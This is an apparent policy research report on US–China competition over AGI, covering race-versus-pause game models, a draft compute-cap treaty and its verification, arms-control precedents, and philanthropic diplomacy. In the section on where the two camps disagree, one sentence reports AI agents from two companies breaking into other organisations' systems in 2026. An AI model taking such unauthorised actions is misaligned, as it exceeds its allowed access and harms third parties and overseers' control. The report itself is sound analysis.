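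A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction will race. One that considers the gap between defeat and extinction ten times as large as the gap between victory and defeat will pause even if its rival doesn't. Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma therefore depends on how much worse their leaders consider extinction than defeat.

Making defeat less terrible has a large effect. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, a mutual pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8, and a state will pause alone when C is above 5.9. This result is the clearest support in either model for improving relations, because the model's measure of how much winning matters includes hostility between the states. That measure also includes how quickly a winner could turn AI into military power, which diplomacy can't change.

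A long lead doesn't make a pause easier. If one state would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, the other pauses only if C is above about 3.6. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the laggard gambles. This weakens the case for Aschenbrenner's plan to get ahead first and negotiate afterwards, unless the leader can force the laggard to stop.

The result depends only modestly on the 15% figure, because in this model a less dangerous race also gains less speed. If racing carried a 5% risk, a mutual pause between equals would need a C of about 2.9 instead of 1.6. The model also assumes, more questionably, that a pause removes all danger while still letting a state build superintelligence first, and a real pause might do neither. Because the states choose only once, the model can't show whether a pause would last.

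The paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Dung is also an author, so the paper isn't independent support for *Against racing to AGI*. Its evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control comes largely from 2023 and 2024, and includes an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025.

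### Where the two camps disagree

Most of the dispute comes down to three beliefs, which affect different parts of the matrix.

The risk of losing control determines how bad it is to race, whether or not rivals race too. Anyone who thinks engineers will probably solve the control problem if they have a few spare months will see a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that races alone seems likely to win safely. Evidence could change this belief. Tan predicts that "warning shots", AI accidents short of the worst, won't slow a race because the prize remains. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Nobody has seen a government, rather than a company, face the same choice.

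The two main critiques of racing rely on opposite assumptions about how decisive winning would be. The dangers Katzke and Futerman describe are greatest if winning is decisive, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about the gains are strongest if it isn't. Racing might still benefit a state between these extremes, if AI brought a large advantage slowly enough for the state to stay in control. Katzke and Futerman reply that a slow advantage would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. That seems right for a rival with plenty of chips and good spies, but less so for one that is short of chips.

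A state's view of its rival's intentions affects both how much it trusts the rival and how much trust it needs to choose agreement. Aschenbrenner writes of China's ruling party, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP." He infers the danger from the party's record, including the detention of Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, and advises planning for an all-out Chinese effort to build artificial general intelligence. The evidence on chips and official plans doesn't show that China is making such an effort now. But holding back reveals little about a country's intentions when it can't easily win, and the same leaders might choose differently if victory looked close.

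Better relations would affect this last belief most directly, and they could also make losing the race less frightening. They would do little to change the mind of an official who thinks AGI will be easy to control. If such officials make the decisions, a donor would probably do more good by funding convincing evidence about the risk of losing control, presented to both governments, than by funding talks.

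## Judging what agreements could restrain and how they could be checked

Two governments that want restraint still have to decide what to restrain, because no single agreement addresses every way hostility makes AGI more dangerous. For example, a hotline does not slow development, and a cap on training does not determine whom the finished system will serve.

### What each kind of cooperation could change

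| Form of cooperation | Effect it would reduce | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channels and exchanges of information | Misjudgement of the rival | Prompt reports from companies, and officials who believe them | False reassurance |
| Shared safety research | The cost of precautions | Methods that work on both countries' systems | Leaks of capability research |
| Limits on training | Speed | Inspections of chips and research | Secret projects |
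| Joint projects | The number of competitors, and hostile aims | Shared control over what the AI is for | A member leaving with everything it has learned |

Incident channels require the least of governments, because neither side has to stop doing anything. But a warning helps only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin.

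With AI, the government that should send the warning may not know what has happened. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack four days after the victim announced the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, Washington would have had no warning to send during those four days through the channel it and Beijing announced in September.

Shared safety research lets a company copy tested methods, so it loses less time by being careful. Sharing safety methods with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In 1962 American officials publicly described the electronic locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install something similar.

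Sharing safety knowledge may achieve little if nobody slows down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leading country and a follower six months behind. In a pessimistic version, where both race at full speed and each finishes regardless of what the other does, the chance of catastrophe is 99%. It is still 94% if the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. If the leader instead slows down and spends more on safety, the same sharing lowers the risk from 90% to 35%. The percentages come from an invented scenario, but the reason for the difference is plausible, since a leader that races has little safety knowledge to share by the time it matters.

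Leaks are hard to avoid because safety and capability research overlap, but tests for dangerous behaviour are probably safer to share than training methods.

Joint projects would change the most and are the hardest to arrange. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority to control atomic energy. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and abandon its own programme first. The Soviet Union refused. A joint AGI project would face the same dispute over who gives up what first. It would reduce the number of competitors only if the members closed their national projects, and a member that left could take a copy of the AI with it.

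### A draft treaty in detail

The most detailed proposals are for limits on training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted 15 articles for an agreement, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers a halt necessary to avoid human extinction, but they accept that governments lack the political will for one today.

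The draft would ban superintelligence and anything that materially advances towards it. It aims to stop progress before an AGI can automate AI research. The United States and China would lead as the initial members of an Executive Council. The council would act only by consensus and have a technical body below it.

The main limit is on how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model:

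- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must hand over their code and data for review and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors, present at the site, must both approve the training in writing.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The ban would apply to models that companies were already building in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Between 50 and 100 models were over the limit by mid-2025, and many of them were free to download. Nobody could recall those models, so the draft lets people keep using them but limits further training of them to 10²³ operations.

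To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues chose the number based on how long illegal training would take on a cluster that small. Sixteen chips running at a realistic rate perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

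Large clusters are easy to find because they are big and use a lot of electricity. The authors expect that intelligence agencies can locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, although the draft depends on finding clusters of 17. Tracking new chips should be easier. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

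Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are being used for. They could watch power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training currently needs far more communication than running a finished model does. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Monitoring built into the chips might eventually replace most of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues thought robust versions were two to five years away.

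Under the draft, each party could ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. The draft models this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a country can't refuse an inspection. But the draft requires the consensus of the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The provision would therefore be weakest against the two countries most able to cheat. The draft relies partly on each country's own spies to fill this gap.

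A party that broke the rules could face sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Other parties would agree not to treat such strikes as aggression. This resembles the threat of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and raises the same doubts about whether anyone would attack a nuclear power.

### Leaving the agreement

The draft has no expiry date, but its limits could be lifted once alignment research has had years of success and experts agree that its methods work. A country could leave earlier, with 12 months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or make them unusable. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

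Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they found, and that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite sanctions. A government that leaves an AI agreement to build superintelligence is the least likely to surrender its chips. They also mention stronger measures, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters. Those might work, but they would also let a hostile government cripple its rival's AI industry during an unrelated crisis.

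Long notice creates another problem if the threat comes from a country outside the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a country that never signed and has just acquired enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the country might overtake signatories that must give a year's notice before leaving. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than most treaties require. However, shorter notice also gives the other signatories less time to respond if one of them leaves.

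None of the eight earlier agreements that Finke surveyed includes a test for when it has succeeded and can end. An AI treaty needs one more than most treaties do, because a permanent ban would forgo large benefits. The test would also have to hold up against attempts to game it by companies that profit from passing. Finke proposes a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but it postpones the hardest decision.

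### Checking what researchers do

A limit on training compute soon becomes too loose if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft agreement therefore also bans research on better general-purpose training methods, on training across small, scattered clusters, and on more efficient AI chips.

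This ban is much harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that used less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is half of what the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail at larger scales, so a secret team would eventually need more chips, but it could make a lot of progress first.

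Scher lists 28 measures that might help check compliance with an agreement. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer their families asylum, interview researchers about their work, or place full-time auditors in AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at power plants since 1978. An AI could read a company's code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets if both governments trusted the AI. Other ideas, such as sting operations and lie detectors, would be hard to distinguish from spying if one rival used them on the other's citizens.

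The main advantage for inspectors is that few people can advance the frontier of AI. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them, and guesses that a ban would reduce their total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. That guess applies best to people who fear their own government, and less well to researchers whose government has ordered them to break the treaty, because they have little to fear from domestic law.

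The advantage may also be temporary. If AI systems do most AI research by the time a treaty is in force, as Scher expects, a secret project would need fewer people who might reveal it. Automated research would also weaken the case for letting countries keep running existing models, as the draft treaty does. Scher and colleagues thought this was safe in August 2025 because those models didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much on their own. Negotiators would have to check whether that was still true of the models that existed when they signed.

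### The clock on verification

Even if both countries comply, verification may become harder each month. Gan modeled how quickly this could happen if both countries stop improving their AI but keep accumulating chips. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. That is twice its six-month lag, because much of its speed comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it catches up.

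In the model, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause therefore catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months. The gap between the countries' declared systems hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to notice and react.

For the agreement to hold, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough that both countries will pay for it. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1 and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. If a country is caught cheating in time, it ends up in a race. If the chance of being caught in time is q, cheating is worth q + 3.2(1 − q) on average, which is below 2.5 only if q is more than about 32%.

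Restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, this buys enough monitoring to detect a secret programme after 18 months on average. Such monitoring takes 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of detection, the chance needed to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

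The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never can |
| The leader takes two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do equal safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
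| The follower has as many chips as the leader and doesn't rely on copying | It never can |

Gan describes these inputs as illustrative and warns against reading the dates as treaty lifetimes. Nobody knows what monitoring would cost or how much governments value control over AI. Even an agreement that holds is hardly secure, because a follower that cheated anyway at the minimum level of monitoring would succeed 68% of the time.

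The mechanism is more reliable than the dates. A five-year pause, as the AI Futures Project has proposed, would need much better monitoring at the end than at the beginning. Another solution is to stop the number of chips from growing. Gan's model assumes that it keeps growing, but the draft treaty would let the Executive Council limit chip production. If research capacity stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would no longer shrink.

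Better relations could also delay the deadline. Each country in the model values controlling AI at 4, on top of a value of 1 for surviving. Reducing the 4 to 3 in Gan's formulas makes a secret advance less tempting, so a catch-up time of 4.6 months is enough. The agreement could then hold until about month 30 instead of month 18.9. This is one of the few ways to link hostility to how long an agreement lasts, although the value of control depends on the technology's power as well as on fear of the rival.

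### Losing the ability to restrain AI

Governments may also lose the option before they sign anything. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett identifies 15 ways this could happen and judges how easily governments could reverse each. Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty, so the paper is not an independent assessment of whether such a treaty is needed.

Some of the 15 involve hardware. Smugglers could scatter chips too widely for anyone to find, or chip-making could spread to many more companies. Barnett considers both difficult to reverse. But governments that refused to admit inspectors or failed to punish cheating could change their minds.

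Five developments would be almost impossible to undo, including continued progress in algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights of leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. A government that trained a dangerous model and then deleted every copy could not prove to its rival that it had done so.

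Progress in algorithms could close the window quickly or slowly. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A hundredfold fall would take about four years at the lower rate and 13 months at the higher one.

Diplomacy mostly affects the reversible obstacles to an agreement. If relations improve in 2032, the two governments can start admitting inspectors, but they can't withdraw an algorithm that everyone has learned. A donor who thinks AGI is near therefore has some reason to fund measures now that keep an agreement possible, such as better records of where chips are. Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can tell when the point of no return will come. That uncertainty is real, but the same argument would have supported restrictions at almost any time in the past decade, so we can't use it to decide when restrictions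 would do more good than harm.

### What nuclear agreements have stopped

In 1986 the political scientist Ted Greenwood found that no arms control agreement had stopped a technology that the United States wanted and could build. Missiles with several warheads fit his finding. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers in 1972 but didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States was ahead in multiple-warhead technology, and its number of strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

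The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also from 1972, is less of an exception than it seems. It limited each country to two sites for shooting down missiles, and later to one, but the defences of the time couldn't have stopped a large attack, and Congress voted to close the only American site almost as soon as it was ready. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences again.

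The record improved soon after Greenwood wrote. In 1987 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of missiles, including some that the United States had been deploying in Europe for four years. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty. The United States did want its missiles, but partly to bargain with, since President Reagan had offered in 1981 to cancel their deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own.

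The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) went further, limiting each side to 6,000 deployed warheads under the treaty's counting rules. According to Scher and colleagues, each side had to phase out more than 4,000 to comply. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and both countries shared nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. The 2010 New START treaty lowered the limit to 1,550.

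Some of these cuts would have happened without the treaties. In the autumn of 1991, as the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union was close to collapse, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. That supports Tomasik's view that better relations lead to restraint, but it leaves less credit for the treaties themselves. Their clearest contribution probably came later, because an agreement made when relations are good can evidently last for some time after they worsen. Inspections under New START continued for six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and stopped only when the pandemic began. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty ended in February 2026.

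START doesn't refute Greenwood, because it reduced the number of weapons that both countries already had in excess, and neither gave up a new capability. An AGI treaty would require them to forgo a capability that neither has yet and that might bring lasting dominance. The nearest precedent is the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. The US Army had been developing a laser that could damage eyesight, and the Pentagon cancelled it that year. But nobody expected blinding lasers to decide a war, so countries lost little by giving them up.

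### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They may keep dangerous germs for vaccines and defensive research. The convention does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

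The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and broke it from the start. Around 1973 it created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and prepared weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

On 2 April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth and raised it publicly in 1980, but they couldn't prove it, and some respected American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team to the city, which mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most of them had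 been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Even after this accident, the outside world took another ten years to learn how large the programme was. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat laboratories, defected to Britain and described the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. He later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in late 1991 and found nothing. Regular inspections in both countries might have removed that excuse much earlier, although Soviet leaders might have continued the programme anyway.

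The treaty seems to have had little effect on either superpower during the Cold War. The United States had already given up biological weapons, largely because they added little to its nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union ignored the ban. The treaty may have discouraged smaller countries, and it gave the American and British governments a legal basis for confronting Moscow once they had a witness.

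Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the result in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

### Whether AI is more like missiles or germs

A ban on large training runs would have some of the advantages of START. Inspectors can count chips, a handful of companies make the best ones, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images revealed a huge radar that the Soviet Union was building at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually tore it down. A data centre with 100,000 chips would be similarly easy to spot, though it would be harder to tell what the chips were computing.

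A ban on AI research would be much more like the Biological Weapons Convention, because the research needs little equipment and the same laboratory can do legal and illegal projects. Inspectors also can't assume that an insider will reveal a violation. Tens of thousands of people worked in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, probably more than can now advance frontier AI, and it took about 16 years for a senior insider to expose it. Whistleblowers would be more likely to expose a secret American project than a Chinese one, which might make Washington more reluctant to rely on them to check compliance.

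AI also leaves less room for undetected cheating than nuclear weapons did. When each side had thousands of warheads, a few hidden missiles made little difference. If the first superintelligence brings lasting dominance, a single hidden project could be decisive, so an AI treaty would need stricter inspections than START. But stricter inspections reveal more, and Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also endanger a country. Gan's model leaves out that danger and counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so its dates may be too optimistic.

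The odds therefore vary greatly between forms of cooperation. A working incident channel is a realistic goal for the next few years, because it restricts nothing that either government wants to do. Sharing some safety tests is plausible for the same reason. A verified cap on training, with limits on research, is unlikely unless both governments come to believe that they themselves would lose control of the technology. In that case they would no longer want AGI, and Greenwood's finding wouldn't apply. Officials would then need a workable treaty quickly, and donors could help by funding the slow technical work beforehand, such as methods that let an inspector confirm what a chip is doing without learning its owner's secrets.

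## Estimating what a charity can do to relations between states

Private donors have funded dialogues between experts, research on agreements, and exchange programmes, all of which might make rival governments less hostile or more willing to agree. A handful of cases suggest that such work can influence a treaty. The effect of one more grant is much harder to estimate, because governments negotiate and quarrel for many reasons at once.

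### Pugwash and Dartmouth

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts or former officials of rival states. Participants can explore ideas that a serving official would need permission to mention, and they usually brief their own governments afterwards. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, which first brought American and Soviet scientists together in 1957, when they had almost no other way to discuss nuclear weapons.

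Pugwash played a fairly well-documented part in the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. American negotiators wanted inspectors in the Soviet Union who could tell earthquakes from secret nuclear tests, and the Soviet side objected. Pugwash participants suggested sealed seismic detectors instead. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, says that President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. The idea helped the talks along, but the treaty never used the detectors. It left the problem unsolved by keeping underground tests, the kind that resemble earthquakes, legal.

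Martin (2022), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, tests a more ambitious claim, that Pugwash changed Soviet policy on missile defence. The claim has three links:

1. American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists that missile defences would speed up the arms race and tempt each side to strike first in a crisis.
2. The Soviet scientists passed this argument on to their leaders.
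3. The leaders agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 because of it.

The evidence gets weaker at each link. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans. Soviet scientists certainly had access to their leaders, but hardly any record survives of what the scientists told them. And the leaders may already have decided that missile defence wouldn't work, in which case they gave up little and would have signed anyway. Martin thinks this is about as likely as the scientists' argument having been crucial.

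The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt is more confident, crediting Pugwash and a related study group with a radical change in Moscow's position. Martin's caution seems better founded, because there is so little evidence from inside the Soviet government. She also chose this case because it looked like one of the biggest successes of its kind. That choice makes sense if a few big successes account for most of the value of such dialogues, but it means the typical dialogue probably achieves much less.

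The Dartmouth Conference, a dialogue between American and Soviet (later Russian) citizens, began in 1960. The Sustained Dialogue Institute counts 142 three-day meetings by mid-2015. The evidence of an effect is mostly testimony. In Russian Peace and Democracy's interview *George Sherry (Dartmouth Group), 1992*, Sherry, a former UN official who took part, says the process had "an enormous impact on the Russians". According to the publisher's synopsis of a history of the conference, on Blackwell's website, its impact was substantial but can never be measured precisely. Efforts to prevent wars often have this problem, because when no war follows a dialogue, it is hard to tell whether the dialogue prevented one.

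A more recent case is easier to trace. In 2020, part of the Chinese military apparently feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials raised this fear in unofficial dialogues, that word of it reached the Pentagon's leaders, and that they called their Chinese counterparts to deny that an attack was coming. But General Mark Milley, who made one of the calls, later told Congress that he had acted on intelligence reports, so the Pentagon might have called even without the dialogues.

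### Dialogues on AI

Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. One of them, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. It has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The participants publish joint statements because they hope governments will listen to famous scientists from different countries who agree. The 2025 Shanghai statement called for red lines and for research on AI that is safe by design.

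What is said at such meetings could plausibly reach China's leaders. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July about losing control of AI that improves itself. Xi now talks about human control of AI too. But Zheng could have formed his view by reading published papers, and there is no public evidence that the meetings influenced Xi.

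The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a more policy-focused dialogue since October 2019, with 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* says the dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of military AI terms side by side. This is a small result for nearly seven years of meetings, but a useful one, because each government can easily mistake what the other means by "AGI" or "superintelligence".

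Participants claim larger effects. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reported that Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, credits years of unofficial talks with making possible the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Sarah Beran, who was President Biden's top China official on the National Security Council, said her colleagues used unofficial (Track II) meetings to float ideas for restoring the military contacts that China had cut off in 2022. Beran's account is more valuable because she saw what the government did with the ideas, but she is about to lead an organisation that runs such dialogues. Neither she nor Shanahan can know what officials would have done without the talks.

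Timing can make a dialogue look more effective than it was. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe travelling to China to discuss loss of control over AI, two weeks before the May 2026 summit at which Trump and Xi agreed to start official AI talks. Governments prepare summits for far longer than two weeks, but a grant report could easily present the trip as a cause of the agreement.

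Comparing many dialogues doesn't remove this problem. One analysis that Founders Pledge cites found official mediation about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it. But governments are more likely to permit unofficial talks when they already want to settle, so the talks and the settlement may both result from better relations.

### Research that waits for a political opening

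Research on agreements, by contrast, can go unused for years and then give officials a workable plan when they want one. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons, is probably the best example. Private foundations, including the Carnegie Corporation, had supported research at Harvard on what might happen to the Soviet arsenal if the country broke up. In November 1991 one of the researchers, Ashton Carter, briefed senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. An earlier proposal for aid had just collapsed, but within days of the briefing the Senate approved a new version by 86 votes to 8. The programme later deactivated more than 7,000 warheads.

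The foundations deserve only part of the credit. A coup attempt in Moscow that August had already alarmed Nunn, who had helped write the failed proposal. But the research was ready when he needed it, and a study commissioned that month would have been finished too late.

Private groups have also tested verification before governments would. In July 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental charity, set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. This showed that the Soviet government would allow foreign monitors on its territory, about a year and a half before it accepted inspections in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. How much the project contributed to that acceptance is again uncertain, because Mikhail Gorbachev was already looking for ways to show openness. Work on confirming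 what an AI chip is computing could play a similar part if the two governments ever want to limit training.

Policy research can also increase hostility. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted policymakers to have better technical advice on AI. In 2020 two of the centre's researchers recommended restricting exports of chip-making equipment to China, and one of them later worked on technology policy at the National Security Council. The US government imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022. It is unclear how much the research contributed to the controls, which may have made AI safer by slowing the race. But a donor who counts the centre's influence as a success should also count any resentment the controls caused in Beijing as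 a harm.

### Exchanges and education

Exchange programmes assume that people who know foreigners personally are less likely to fear or despise them. A lot of evidence supports this for relations between individuals. A 2006 review of many studies, which Founders Pledge cites, found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice, so differences in contact account for less than 5% of the variation in prejudice. Founders Pledge still chooses not to rely on this research when it funds dialogues. Most of the research concerns groups such as black and white student roommates, and a dispute over Taiwan or chips may have little to do with prejudice.

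In a study closer to the question, the political scientist Calvert Jones compared American students who had just returned from a term abroad with students who were about to leave. The returning students didn't feel more strongly that they belonged to an international community, and if anything they felt more attached to the United States. But they saw other countries as less threatening. That matters more to a donor who worries about enmity, so a programme might do some good even if it doesn't reduce nationalism.

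The weak step is from influencing students to influencing governments. Alexander Yakovlev, the favourite success story of exchange programmes, studied at Columbia University in 1958, the first year of an official US-Soviet exchange, and became a leading architect of Gorbachev's reforms in the 1980s. But he wrote harshly about the United States for years after he came home, and his decade as ambassador to Canada may have influenced him more. Oleg Kalugin, who was at Columbia on the same exchange, was working for the KGB.

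Causation also runs the other way, because governments cut exchanges when relations worsen. President Trump ended the Fulbright exchange with China in 2020. The number of Americans studying in China fell from more than 11,000 in 2018–19 to 211 in 2021–22, largely because of the pandemic.

The biggest drawback of this work for AGI is how long it takes to have an effect. Yakovlev took more than 25 years to reach an influential position. Education programmes that try to make schoolchildren less nationalistic would take even longer, and foreign charities can hardly run them in China, where the police supervise foreign non-profits. A donor who expects AGI within ten years should probably leave this work to others. Governments already pay for most of it, and the US State Department spends roughly $700 million a year on educational and cultural exchanges.

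### What donors spend

In 2022 Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* put peace-related grants at less than 1% of all philanthropic giving. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest funders, provided $460 million for nuclear security over three decades, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. It invested $100 million between 2015 and 2020, then left the field with a final $30 million for 2021 to 2023.

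MacArthur's withdrawal reveals little about whether more modest grants work, because hardly any charity could have met its deadline. The programme aimed to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025, and MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that a review found it would not meet its goals in time. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, from one of the grantees, notes that the board made its decision despite significant evidence that grantees had influenced nuclear policy in many areas. The programme does show that even $100 million wasn't enough to get governments to give up material they wanted to keep.

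In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected the withdrawal to leave a gap of about $5 million a year, after counting new funders such as Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. In 2025 Longview, Founders Pledge and others formed a consortium, because many nuclear projects need more money than one funder will give. It received nearly 500 applications in its first round and gave $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*.

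Dialogues are cheaper, usually costing $100,000 to $300,000 a session according to Founders Pledge. It justifies good hotels and business-class flights because they attract influential people, who it says often speak most frankly at the bar. In 2025 its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave about $930,000 to dialogues and related briefings. This included $200,000 for talks between American and Chinese experts on advanced AI and biosecurity, and $250,000 for a dialogue on AI with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make much of the equipment that advanced AI needs. The Packard Foundation gave the International Dialogues on AI Safety $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*).

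Founders Pledge gives two main reasons for funding dialogues. Governments control far more money than donors, so a small change in policy can be worth a great deal. Dialogues can also bring ideas to officials in Beijing, where a foreign donor can't simply fund a think tank to lobby them.

### Whether the field is neglected

Founders Pledge estimates that unofficial diplomacy involving the United States receives only $1 million to $4 million a year from all philanthropy. The figure is plausible, since holding each of the 12 AI dialogues once or twice a year at the usual cost per meeting would take $1.2 million to $7.2 million.

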